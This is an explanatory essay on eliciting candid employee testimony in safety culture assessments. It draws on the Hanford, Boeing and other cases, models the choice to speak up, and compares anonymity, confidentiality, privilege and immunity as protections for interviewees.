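# Getting Candid Testimony in Safety Culture Interviews and Focus Groups

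## What assessors ask employees, and why the answers may be incomplete

Safety culture is the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it competes with other goals, such as output or deadlines. The idea became more prominent after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when an international group of nuclear experts listed a general lack of safety culture among its findings. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023) traces its spread from the nuclear industry to medicine, transport and nearly every other field where mistakes can kill.

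Much of an organisation's culture can't be observed directly. Assessors often use a scheme from Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations at MIT, who distinguished between what a visitor can see (buildings, banners, rituals), the values people profess, and the assumptions they have stopped noticing. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of the companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy, gives an example in *A Guide to Safety Culture Evaluation* (2015). A company hangs up "safety first" banners, and everyone acts accordingly on an ordinary day, but managers allow shortcuts under deadline pressure. If that happens often enough, the workforce comes to take for granted that meeting the schedule matters more than safety.

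An assessor, the person or body that interviews employees to judge the safety culture, most wants that last kind of knowledge and can ask for it in two ways. An interview is a private conversation between one employee and one or two assessors, who work from a list of mostly open questions. A focus group is a discussion among a handful of employees, led by a facilitator, in which they respond to each other as well as to the questions. Surveys are quicker and reach more people, as Key and colleagues note, but they yield less detail. Many assessors therefore run a survey first, then use interviews or focus groups to find out what the scores mean.

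### How an assessment runs

In the EFCOG procedure, management commissions the assessment and a team carries it out. For a workforce of 4,000, the team has six to twelve members. Its leader usually comes from the organisation being assessed, but at least one member should come from outside.

The team fills the focus groups by stratified random sampling, which means dividing the workforce into parts and drawing at random within each. If 40% of employees work in production, 40% of the groups should come from production. The team might randomly pick four of ten production crews, then invite twelve randomly chosen people from each, hoping that eight will attend. An organisation of fewer than 1,000 people might need ten to twelve groups, while one of more than 5,000 might need as many as thirty or forty.

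An individual interview lasts less than an hour and takes place in a neutral room without windows. One team member asks questions and another takes notes. They begin by explaining, from a script, that the interviewee was chosen at random, that no names will go to management or into the report, and that the team will destroy its notes at the end. Confidentiality is a better word for this than EFCOG's term, anonymity, because the two assessors know who is talking. The interviewers ask for experiences from the past two years, with specific examples and rough dates where possible. Sample questions cover what happens when a colleague raises a safety concern, and what subtle forms of retaliation an outsider would miss. Two others cover what happens to someone who makes an honest mistake that affects safety, and what happens to someone whose mistake affects production. The difference between those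 two answers is often more informative than either answer alone.

A focus group lasts 60 to 90 minutes and covers four to six questions. The note-taker identifies speakers only by number, and EFCOG advises against mixing employees with managers, especially managers from their own chain of command. Anyone uneasy about talking in front of colleagues can ask for a private interview. However, supervisors usually have to approve their staff's attendance, so they know who attended.

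The findings go to senior leaders first, then to the unions and the department's local managers, and finally to the workforce, at meetings that management leads with the team's support.

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects nuclear companies to do much the same for themselves. ONR's *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025) sets a minimum of one full self-assessment every five years and one independent assessment every ten. ONR's inspectors also conduct narrower studies, typically where safety performance has been poor, following ONR's *Methods for assessing culture and diagnosing organisational problems* (2024). They choose people who are likely to offer insight and avoid relying on volunteers, because people who would never volunteer often hold the views most worth hearing. They continue until new conversations stop producing new findings, a point known as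 saturation. ONR suggests 16 interviews or eight focus groups as a rough guide. Choosing people deliberately finds better-informed interviewees than a random draw does, but their colleagues may wonder why the regulator wanted them, since they can't say they were picked by chance.

In ONR's sample interview, the inspector first asks the employee to describe a typical day. This puts the employee at ease and lets the inspector see whether they mention safety unprompted. Later the inspector asks about a recent job that somebody stopped for safety reasons, and how management responded.

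Shaw (2021), a principal inspector at ONR, gives an insider's account of one such study in *Influencing improvements in safety culture using qualitative research methods*. In 2018 inspectors talked to staff at a company after a series of safety rule breaches. Participants agreed that management put the work programme before safety, and most were actively disengaged from their work. The company began making improvements, and in 2020 the inspectors returned and held five focus groups, each drawn from a single rank or role: front-line workers, first-line managers, middle managers, union safety representatives, and the staff charged with changing the culture. They also interviewed managers by video and watched work on two shifts. Perceptions of management's commitment had improved, but workers still spoke of "the blue hats" and "the white hats", after the helmets that workers and managers wore.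 The inspectors made this division, which no survey item would have covered, a key finding.

### What candor is

Candor means answering with what one knows and believes, including what the employer would not want to hear. Candid answers can still be inaccurate. EFCOG warns assessors to expect some interviewees whose answers rest on a single event more than ten years old, and a lone interviewee who describes an apparently severe problem for which assessors find no other evidence. Both kinds of interviewee may be candid. The lone interviewee may be mistaken, the only person who noticed the problem, or the only one willing to talk about it.

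Whistleblowing differs from an assessment interview because the employee starts it and chooses whom to tell, usually with a particular wrong in mind. In an assessment, the assessor approaches the employee and sets the questions. The EFCOG script discourages interviewees from using the session to report specific concerns about safety, security or quality, and directs them to the company's internal channels. This is slightly awkward for interviewers, who still want specific examples. The exception is imminent danger, which the team must report at once, and EFCOG concedes that protecting the speaker's identity may then be impossible.

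Much of the relevant research concerns a third kind of speech, which organisational psychologists call employee voice. Morrison (2022), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defines it as informal, discretionary communication up the hierarchy that aims at improvement, and excludes whistleblowing to outsiders. Here too, the employee starts the conversation. Having to raise the subject is one obstacle to speaking up, and an assessor's direct question removes it, so findings about voice apply only partly to interviews.

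Compelled testimony is at the other extreme, since the law can punish a witness who refuses to answer. Assessment interviews are voluntary, but they can come uncomfortably close to being compelled. ONR acknowledges that its inspectors have legal powers and may intimidate the people they interview, so participants receive a sheet explaining that this is not an inspection and that they may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The sheet's full answer to whether taking part carries any risk is "No." Yet Shaw explains that if inspectors come across something that may call for formal enforcement, they stop the research and switch to their ordinary regulatory role. He adds that they would handle such a case sensitively to avoid discouraging future participants.

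### Four places where a fact can be lost

Between the workplace and the report, a fact about safety can drop out in four places.

Employees may not know the answer to an assessor's question. Sometimes they don't know what the next team does, but more often they are too familiar with their own culture to notice it. *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions* (Branch and Olson, 2011), written for the US nuclear regulator, concludes that some of the most powerful parts of a culture operate as assumptions that individuals cannot reliably report. This is why ONR wants independent assessors to be culturally distinct from the company they assess.

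Answers may be incomplete because assessors never asked about a subject. Six questions in 90 minutes leave most subjects uncovered, and a two-year window excludes older events. The inspectors in Shaw's case did not explore in 2018 whether staff felt able to raise concerns. This became a theme only in the second study, so they had to piece together a comparison from examples the earlier participants had happened to give.

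The employee may know the fact, hear the question and keep quiet.

Assessors may also leave out things that employees tell them. ONR tells inspectors to discard material that does not bear on the research objective. EFCOG prefers a small set of manageable recommendations to an exhaustive list, and for small groups it suggests reporting at a higher level so that nobody can recognise the individuals. That precaution is sound, but averaging results across a department can hide a problem confined to one crew of nine.

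It is hard to tell from a transcript alone why interviewees left something out. EFCOG's list of puzzles includes the case in which interviewees never mention a practice that incident investigations or direct observation show to be seriously deficient. They may have stopped noticing it, the questions may have missed it, or they may have decided to say nothing. Better sampling and better questions help with the first two explanations but do little about the third, which depends on what employees expect to happen if they speak.

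### A model of the employee's choice

That decision can be put as a comparison of expected gains and losses. An employee speaks if

**chance of being heard × value of the change**

exceeds

**(chance of being identified × chance of reprisal if identified × size of the loss) + social discomfort of speaking.**

"Being heard" here means that the employee's statement brings about the change. The value of being heard is what the change is worth to the employee, including their concern for other people's safety. Reprisal is any harm done to an employee for speaking, from dismissal to exclusion from good projects. All the amounts have to be in the same unit, and money is convenient.

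Suppose a technician knows that her crew signs off valve checks it has not carried out. Stopping this would be worth $10,000 to her, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that telling the assessor would stop it, so her expected gain from telling is $2,000. She also thinks there is a 25% chance that her manager would work out who talked and, if he did, a 20% chance that he would punish her, costing her $100,000 in lost pay and prospects. Her expected loss from punishment is 0.25 × 0.20 × $100,000, or $5,000. She also finds it unpleasant to describe her colleagues' conduct to a stranger and would pay $500 to avoid it. The total of $5,500 is more than the $2,000 she expects to gain, so she tells the assessor that the checks are going fine.

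The table shows how far each figure would have to move, with the others unchanged, before she would speak, and what might move it.

| Term | Her figure | She speaks if it is | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being heard | 20% | above 55% | Visible action on earlier findings; an assessor with access to the top |
| Value of the change | $10,000 | above $27,500 | Little that an assessor controls, beyond asking about what matters to staff |
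| Chance of being identified | 25% | below 7.5% | Anonymity, confidentiality, removal of telling details |
| Chance of reprisal if identified | 20% | below 6% | Immunity, enforced bans on retaliation; privilege, where the threat is a legal one |
| Size of the loss | $100,000 | below $30,000 | Compensation, reinstatement, contracts that put less at stake |
| Social discomfort | $500 | no figure is low enough | A private interview, a group of equals, a skilled interviewer |

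The three risk terms multiply, so modest reductions in all of them can greatly reduce the expected loss. Halving each one cuts it from $5,000 to $625, which is low enough for her to talk. But one very large term can keep the expected loss high. If she stood to lose $1 million, the chance of identification would have to fall below 0.75% before she spoke, and few assessors could honestly promise that.

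Protecting employees' identities also won't get them to speak up if they expect nothing to change. Suppose the technician puts her chance of being heard at 4%. Her expected gain is then $400, which is less than the cost of the discomfort alone, so she stays silent even if nobody could ever identify her. The EFCOG script focuses on identification, with promises about names and notes. It includes nothing about what management will do with the answers unless the team leader adds it to the statement of purpose. Elsewhere, EFCOG advises against starting a new assessment until the team leader has checked that the organisation made sufficient progress on the last one, because employees lose confidence in the process when nothing is done.

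The terms are less independent than they look in the arithmetic. Dates and examples make a statement more likely to be heard but also make its author easier to identify. The gain from speaking is also only the difference that one person's statement makes. A technician who assumes that one of the other fifteen interviewees will mention the valve checks has less reason to mention them herself, and all sixteen may reason the same way.

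The model omits some things. People who have kept quiet for years may do so again from habit, without weighing anything. Someone who fears nothing for herself may stay quiet out of loyalty because she does not want to get the crew into trouble. Others speak out of conscience when anyone weighing the odds would stay silent. People who do weigh the odds may badly misjudge them, and they act on the odds they perceive. A confidentiality promise therefore encourages the technician to speak only if she believes it, whether or not it will be kept. She might also give a partial answer, telling the assessor that the checks "sometimes get squeezed when we're busy", which is true, commits her to very little, and will probably go into the notes as a comment about workload.

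## Fear of reprisal and the belief that speaking is useless

The technician who kept quiet about the valve checks might have expected her manager to punish her, or expected that telling the assessor would change nothing. Many employees have both reasons, but the remedies differ, and an assessor who confuses the reasons will choose the wrong remedy.

Reprisal, also called retaliation, is harm done to an employee because he or she spoke up. Harm that follows a complaint is a reprisal only if the complaint helped to cause it. A chilling effect is silence among people who have not been punished themselves but have seen or heard of someone who seemed to be punished for speaking up, whether or not that person actually was. Futility is the belief that speaking up will change nothing.

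If employees decide whether to speak by weighing the harm they expect against the benefit, fear of reprisal increases the harm and a belief that speaking is useless reduces the benefit, so a promise of confidentiality helps only with fear. One way to tell them apart is to ask employees what they think would have happened if they had spoken. "They'd have taken me off the project" suggests fear and a need for protection, while "they'd have thanked me and carried on" suggests a belief that speaking is useless.

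Fear of reprisal and the belief that speaking is useless can come from the same event. If a manager sidelines an engineer for reporting a fault and then leaves the fault in place, everyone watching learns that speaking up is dangerous and doesn't work.

### Two neighbouring ideas

Psychologists usually discuss fear of speaking in terms of psychological safety. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defined it in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a colleague. Because psychological safety is a property of the team, it can differ widely between two crews under the same director.

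The nuclear industry uses the term "safety conscious work environment". The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) describes this as one where staff feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, intimidation, harassment or discrimination. The term applies to a whole workplace and covers only concerns about safety.

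Fear of reprisal is different from the belief that speaking is useless. People may feel free to raise concerns and still be sure that nobody will act on them. There is some evidence that the two beliefs have different effects. In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) pooled earlier research and found that speaking up was more strongly related to whether people think they have influence, while withholding was more strongly related to psychological safety. These findings are mostly correlations, and beliefs may follow behaviour as well as cause it. Still, they suggest that an assessor who removes fear will hear fewer evasions, but not necessarily more ideas.

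### What employees keep from their bosses

The best-known interview study of the subject, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), covered only 40 people, all full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students at a large urban university. They worked in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. Each interview lasted 25 to 45 minutes, and the researchers promised confidentiality.

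Thirty-four of the 40 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. About half generally felt comfortable speaking up, and nearly a quarter said outright that they did not. The subject they most often kept quiet about was the competence or performance of a colleague or superior (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked and ideas for improving it (35%). A fifth had not raised concerns about ethics or fairness.

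Their reasons overlapped, since most people gave more than one:

| Reason for silence | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Being seen as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

Many also mentioned their own inexperience or junior rank (32.5%), or a hierarchical or unsupportive organisation (30%).

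Slightly more people mentioned futility than retaliation in the narrow sense, and both were less common than worries about reputation and relationships. Milliken and colleagues reconstruct the sequence their interviewees seemed to have in mind. Someone who gets a name as a troublemaker loses credibility, colleagues stop including and helping them, their work gets worse, and eventually their career suffers. The employee loses as much as they would from a formal punishment, but because no manager ever decided to punish anyone, a rule against retaliation does little to prevent this.

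Twenty-six of the 34 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to be cautious after being rebuked themselves. Others had felt the chilling effect of seeing or hearing about what happened to someone else.

The sample was young, and people who volunteer for a study of speaking up may have more to say about it than others do. But MBA students probably like to think of themselves as people who speak up, which would lead them to under-report silence. The percentages are best read as a rough ranking of the reasons, not as estimates for a nuclear plant or a software company.

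These 34 people told an interviewer, usually with a tape recorder running, about things they had not told their bosses. This is encouraging for assessors, because employees who stay silent with a manager may still talk to an outsider who asks directly and has no say over their pay.

### Rules that nobody states

Employees don't always weigh the likely consequences before keeping quiet. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation, who held back even suggestions that would have helped the company, and then ran surveys.

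They identified five such beliefs. Employees assume that a boss will take criticism of a procedure personally. They think they need solid data or a finished solution before raising a problem, and that they must not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others. They also expect speaking up to hurt their careers. These beliefs were widespread, and they helped explain silence even after accounting for other known causes.

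People who follow these rules may not feel afraid; speaking up just seems out of place to them. An employee asked "Do you fear retaliation?" can therefore truthfully answer no and still withhold a great deal. The rule about solid data matters especially in safety work, where an early warning is often a hunch with no data behind it yet. An assessor can counter this rule by explicitly asking for half-formed worries.

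Employees may also have learned these rules before they took the job. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, describes employees absorbing them from dealings with authority over time. If so, people arrive at a new employer already cautious, and a few months of good management may not change that. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* summarises a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of them among healthcare workers, in which Morrison, See and Pan found that a sense of powerlessness also played a key part in silence. People without power have reason to expect that nobody will listen to them or protect them.

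### Hanford

The Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant at Hanford, in Washington State, is meant to turn much of the site's 56 million gallons of radioactive waste into glass. Bechtel is building it for the US Department of Energy. On 1 July 2010, Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager at the subcontractor URS, raised safety concerns at a project meeting, including whether the plant's vessels would mix waste adequately. Managers removed him from the project the next day.

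He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees the department's nuclear weapons sites. The Board interviewed 45 witnesses, some under oath in closed hearings, and examined more than 30,000 pages. It investigated how his removal had affected everyone else and deliberately left his legal claim of retaliation to others.

The Board found in Recommendation 2011-1 that the project had a "chilled atmosphere". The project already knew about the technical issues Tamosaitis had listed, so removing him concealed nothing. But staff firmly believed that people who kept dissenting could be removed. When the Board reported, he was in a basement cubicle with no meaningful work, which many colleagues saw as a constant reminder of that risk. A senior safety expert testified to feeling next in line for removal, and a senior department official confirmed under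 oath that the worry was justified. EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety* (2011) gives Tamosaitis's lawyer's account, which is that he was reassigned after questioning whether Bechtel had met a milestone that brought it a multimillion-dollar bonus.

Employees also believed that speaking up was useless. One safety expert told the Board that employees would not use the department's official programme for raising concerns and expected the people running it to "bury issues".

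Even testimony that the Board had requested could lead to a rebuke. At a public hearing in October 2010, a nuclear safety specialist declined to defend the department's standard figure of 1.0 centimetre per second for how fast radioactive particles settle out of the air. The project already had a study that put the right range for Hanford at 0.1 to 0.3 centimetres per second. Several witnesses confirmed that senior department managers rebuked the specialist at the debriefing, though the witnesses differed on the exact words.

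The department had meanwhile done its own review, which found that some staff feared retaliation but most did not. The Board pointed out that management had escorted staff to their interviews. The escorts are a good reason to doubt the majority's answers, although they don't establish how many people would have answered differently without them. The two inquiries also differed in that the Board was pursuing specific allegations and could take sworn testimony.

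The Board also wanted to know whether other sites had the same trouble, so in 2012 and 2013 the department had its sites and contractors assess themselves. Some of these assessments were run in ways likely to frighten interviewees. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Evaluation of Line Self-Assessments of Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2014) describes focus groups held in a glass-walled break room off a lobby that people walked through to reach the toilets and two classrooms. At another site, visitors to the interview rooms had to be escorted by the manager's administrative assistant. Some managers ran focus groups themselves, and one group of union members asked for their manager to leave. In one case supervisors chose the interviewees. Employees at most of the sites the reviewers visited doubted that the surveys were anonymous, because every government computer displays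 a sign-on notice that activity may be monitored.

Assessors sometimes heard about employees' fears but did not pass them on to senior management. One report recorded that some employees worried about retribution, but its conclusion on leadership quoted only one interviewee, who said, "The vast majority of the work force does not feel retribution." Two others described bullying and humiliation, then concluded that these "could eventually lead to conditions favorable to a chilled work environment". Both stated that nobody had expressed concern about retaliation for raising *safety* concerns. The reviewers found several interview comments expressing fear of retaliation in general, which the narrower wording left out. The industry's definition has the same weakness. Branch and Olson found that trust, respect and fairness tend to fail together, so a crew whose foreman humiliates people over holiday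 schedules is unlikely to be frank with him about safety problems.

The reviewers advised against drawing firm conclusions about the whole department from the combined results. EFCOG's 2015 guide opens with these self-evaluations as background. The Board closed its recommendation in July 2019, eight years after issuing it. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019), the chairman wrote that the department had adequately addressed the underlying causes.

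### Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety culture. The panel reported its findings in February 2024, in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Over 11 weeks, the panel held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with employees of Boeing and the FAA, which regulates it. The Boeing interviewees came from six locations and ranged from line workers to a board member. The panel also studied seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of company documents.

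The panel paid particular attention to about 1,000 Boeing employees who inspect and approve work on the regulator's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they must sometimes refuse what it wants. Boeing had reorganised to protect them, and the panel thought this had helped, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some of these employees said that after they raised concerns, their superiors treated them differently or gave them different assignments they had not asked for. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, an account of panel members' Senate testimony in April 2024, adds that some employees reported not getting an expected raise after they brought up safety concerns. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

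In the wider workforce, the panel found that a manager who set an employee's pay could also investigate that employee's safety report, which made some people hesitate to file one. Employees doubted that reports made through Speak Up, the company's online reporting channel, were really anonymous. Those who did file reports often never learned the outcome. The first two problems can make employees afraid to report, and the third can make reporting seem useless, so better anonymity alone would not have fixed the system.

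Employees preferred to take safety issues to their own managers. This may suggest that they weren't afraid to speak up, but they may also have trusted a boss they knew more than an unfamiliar system, or believed that nobody should bypass the boss. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded or resolved concerns raised this way.

The FAA's panel did not estimate what share of employees feared retaliation, and there was some pressure on employees in its own interviews. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and several panel members thought employees treated the conversation as an audit. A legal briefing can be innocent, for instance if it covers how to handle proprietary information, but employees still learn from it that the company is paying attention to the interview.

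In its September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each to completion. One recommendation is that Boeing enhance and better explain the anonymity of Speak Up. Boeing could do both without convincing employees, so further interviews are needed to establish whether they believe the explanation.

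### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger whistleblower law, gives both sides' accounts. The company said that her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she flatly denies.

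Her dismissal was reprisal only if it happened at least partly because she had spoken up. It was not reprisal if OpenAI would have dismissed her at the same time for the same reason had she never objected, but it was if the accusation was a pretext. The company may also have received a real complaint about her but would have handled it more gently if she had been easier to work with. That counts as reprisal under the definition used here, because her objection helped cause the harm. Nobody outside the company can tell from the public evidence which of these happened, so an assessor should record the case as a disputed dismissal.

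But her colleagues have to decide what to do without knowing whether the company retaliated. In an invented example, one engineer used to think that openly objecting to a launch carried a 2% risk of dismissal. She now reasons that the risk is 20% if the company did retaliate and still 2% if it didn't. Even if she thinks there is only a 10% chance that it retaliated, her estimate almost doubles, to 3.8%. If she thinks the chance is 50%, her estimate rises to 11%. With $300,000 at stake, that raises her expected loss from $6,000 to $33,000, even though the company may have acted entirely properly.

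The company can do little to reassure her, because showing staff the evidence would expose the man who complained, and withholding it leaves them to guess. Even staff who believe the company's account may conclude that anyone who has annoyed senior people needs a spotless record, which would discourage them from speaking up.

Proof that an employer punished someone for speaking up is rare. Managers seldom write down that motive, and an employer that wants a legitimate reason can usually find one, because few people have a faultless record. Several managers may also share in a decision for different reasons. The best evidence is often how the employer treated others accused of the same thing, but there may be no comparable case for a senior executive.

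The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation than it appears. A safety executive raises objections routinely, so almost any date on which a company dismissed her would fall within weeks of one. At Hanford the interval was a single day and the employee's job was less constantly adversarial, which makes the inference stronger, yet the Board did not take up the retaliation claim. It recommended a non-adversarial review of how the removal was affecting the safety culture. An assessor can ask the same question about the effects of any disputed dismissal, including those of the three researchers OpenAI let go in autumn 2026, without first deciding who was right.

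### When the fear is mistaken

Employers have some grounds for saying that employees exaggerate the danger of speaking up. Milliken and colleagues note that frightened people more easily recall whatever confirms their fear, and so may overestimate the chance of a bad outcome. The unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson describe can keep people quiet even where speaking is safe. People also talk for months about a colleague's dismissal, but not about an engineer who objected and still got her usual raise.

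Employers also have to be able to dismiss people who have spoken up. If a single objection protected an employee from dismissal, the worst-behaved employees would have a strong reason to object early, and the colleagues they mistreat would suffer.

People who stay quiet may have judged their own situation correctly, even if few of those who speak are punished. Those who speak are more likely to have secure positions and approachable bosses.

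Unjustified fear of reprisal initially affects testimony as much as justified fear, because employees act on the risk they perceive. The remedy, however, depends on whether the fear is justified. Where managers do retaliate, an assessor's reassurance may lead someone to speak up and be punished for it. Where they don't, the employer needs to give staff evidence they can check, such as regular figures on how many people raised concerns, how many of those later reported retaliation, and what an investigator from outside their chain of command found.

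## Anonymity, confidentiality, privilege and immunity

An employer may need years to build up evidence of that kind. An assessor has about an hour with each employee but can at least offer protection. Protection comes in several kinds, which both employees and assessors confuse.

Anonymity means that nobody, including the assessor, can link a statement to a person. Confidentiality means that the assessor knows who spoke and promises not to tell. Privilege is a legal rule that keeps people from demanding or using a statement in certain proceedings. Immunity is a promise or rule that nobody will punish the speaker for what the statement reveals. Assessors also promise quotation without attribution, which means only that they will print an employee's words without her name.

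Suppose the technician who kept quiet about the valve checks changes her mind and tells the assessor, "In March our crew signed off eleven valve checks that nobody had done. I signed two of them myself."

| Protection | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The assessor naming her, even under a court order | Her manager recognising the story |
| Confidentiality | The assessor telling her manager, if the assessor keeps the promise | A court ordering the assessor to name her |
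| Quotation without attribution | Readers seeing her name beside the words | Readers working out whose words they are |
| Privilege | Lawyers obtaining or using her statement in the proceedings the rule covers | Lawyers finding the missing checks in the valve records; colleagues shunning her |
| Immunity | Punishment for the two signatures by whoever granted it | Punishment by anyone else; colleagues learning her name |

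A technician who admits signing for a check that nobody did needs more protection than a colleague who only watched. Confidentiality may be enough for the colleague, but the technician also has to consider what happens if it fails, and immunity would then help her most. But immunity schemes tend to cover honest mistakes and exclude deliberate violations like hers, as the US Aviation Safety Reporting System does for pilots. An employer that wants to hear about falsified checks would have to extend immunity to the people who falsified them, and accept that some will escape discipline they deserve.

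A face-to-face interview can be confidential, but it is rarely anonymous, even if the assessor leaves the employee's name out of the notes. Anonymity requires something like an unsigned form in a locked box, but then the assessor can't ask what the writer meant. An assessor who opens an interview by calling it anonymous tells the employee something she can see is untrue, just before asking her to trust the other promises.

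### Working out who spoke

Deductive disclosure means working out who said something from details in the statement or report, although neither gives a name. In an invented example, a site has 400 employees, and the assessor's report attributes the remark about the valve checks to "a senior technician in the valve team with more than fifteen years' service". Her manager opens the staff list and narrows it down:

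1. The valve team makes up 8% of the workforce, which leaves 32 people.
2. About 15% of the team are senior technicians, which leaves five.
3. One in five of those has more than fifteen years' service, which leaves one.

None of these traits is rare, but multiplying the shares gives 400 × 0.08 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.96, or about one person. In a real workforce, rank and length of service go together, so a senior technician with long service is less distinctive than this calculation implies, and a junior technician with twenty years' service is much more distinctive.

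The manager may not have to consider all 400 people. If he knows which 16 the assessors interviewed, the words "valve team" may be enough to identify the speaker. Changing that label would not remove the other clues in the statement, because anyone with the March sign-off sheets can look up who signed exactly two of the eleven checks.

The manager also doesn't have to be certain who spoke to punish someone for it. If everything else in the calculation of her decision stayed the same, the technician would speak only if her chance of being identified fell below 7.5%. If her manager guesses at random among the people who fit the description, at least fourteen people must fit it to bring her risk that low. He may also guess wrong and punish someone who said nothing.

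Statistics can expose people even when every published group is large. Suppose one report shows that 12 of the 40 maintenance staff expect their manager to punish them for reporting a fault. Another report, written for the training department from the same survey, leaves out the apprentices and gives the figure as 9 of 37. A manager who reads both reports can subtract to find that all three apprentices expect punishment, even though both published groups are well above any ordinary minimum size. Publishing percentages would not have hidden this, because 24% of 37 people can only be nine.

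### What the countermeasures cost

Assessors can refuse to publish results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten. To stop readers from working out a smaller group's results by subtraction, they also have to apply the minimum to the difference between any two published groups. The simplest way is to fix one set of groups at the start and refuse later requests for other breakdowns, even reasonable ones.

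Combining answers into larger groups helps protect respondents' identities but makes a local problem harder to find. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a strong version of this protection at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The researchers surveyed 2,245 people, according to VoxDev, about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisors. For some workers, they removed the team identifier from the answers. This did not significantly increase reporting, and the researchers could no longer calculate statistics for each team. That was a serious loss because they found that victims were often isolated within their teams. The workers may not have believed that removing the identifier protected them, or may have worried about something else.

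Quotations are harder to anonymize than numbers. Under the method Shaw describes, inspectors introduce each quotation with the speaker's role or a pseudonym, and the company receives a copy of the report. A manager trying to identify the speaker would use the role to narrow down the possibilities. A pseudonym can be worse, because a reader who finds "Alex" beside four quotations can combine the details from all of them.

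Paraphrasing removes turns of phrase that colleagues would recognise, and a composite quotation merges what several people said, but both reduce the value of the evidence. The talk of "blue hats" and "white hats" that Shaw's inspectors heard would have become something like "relations with management remain distant" in paraphrase, which could describe many companies. With a composite, readers can't tell whether five people share a view or one person holds it strongly, and perhaps nobody holds all of it. An assessor who uses composites should at least label them and state how many people contributed.

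Employees can also check their own quotations before publication. The technician may know that she is the only person on site who still calls a valve by its old number, which no outsider would guess. But people often soften their words when they see them in print, and the sharpest remarks are the most likely to be cut. An assessor can reduce this softening by asking which details would identify her, rather than whether she is happy with the quotation. Checking the quotation also leaves another message connecting her to the assessor.

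When assessors interview more people than they need, managers can infer less from who attended. If the assessors see all 32 members of the valve team, the team's manager learns nothing from any one member's attendance. This might take 32 hours of interviews when six would have been enough, although the extra interviews also produce evidence. Sending extra invitations takes less time but protects people only if nobody sees who attends, and supervisors who approve each absence do see.

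Finally, assessors can destroy their notes, as the EFCOG script promises. Nobody can then leak or demand the notes, but nobody can recheck them either if management disputes a finding or a later team wants to know whether things have improved. A compromise is to destroy everything except a summary without names or dates. The assessors should set the destruction date before the first interview, because destroying records after learning that a court or investigator wants them can be a crime.

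### Whether assurances make people more candid

Experiments give only limited support to the promise of confidentiality that assessors usually open with. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled the experimental literature and found that stronger promises of confidentiality did not generally improve survey response. Promises did help when the questions were sensitive, but the effect was small. Questions about whether one's crew falsifies records are certainly sensitive, so a promise is worth making, but it can't be expected to help much by itself.

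A long promise of confidentiality may even do harm. In *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys* (1992), Singer, Hippler and Schwarz found that elaborate assurances made people less willing to take part than brief ones did. People seem to infer from elaborate assurances that the questions will be threatening. An assessor who reads out a page of guarantees before asking about a typical working day will probably frighten the employee needlessly. A short statement at the start, with a reminder just before the sensitive questions, fits this evidence better.

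Moving from confidentiality to anonymity can have a much larger effect. *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions* (Ong and Weiss, 2000) reports a questionnaire study of 155 undergraduates, with independent evidence for 79 of them about whether they had cheated. Of those who had cheated, 25% admitted it when the form was confidential and 74% when it was anonymous. Telling students that such behaviour was common, or that it was rare, made no difference, which suggests that interviewers may not get more candid answers by saying "lots of people tell us this happens".

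The gap is striking because Ong and Weiss could check the answers, which most such studies can't do. But they studied fewer than 80 students and only one kind of misconduct, and effects in other populations are smaller or less consistent.

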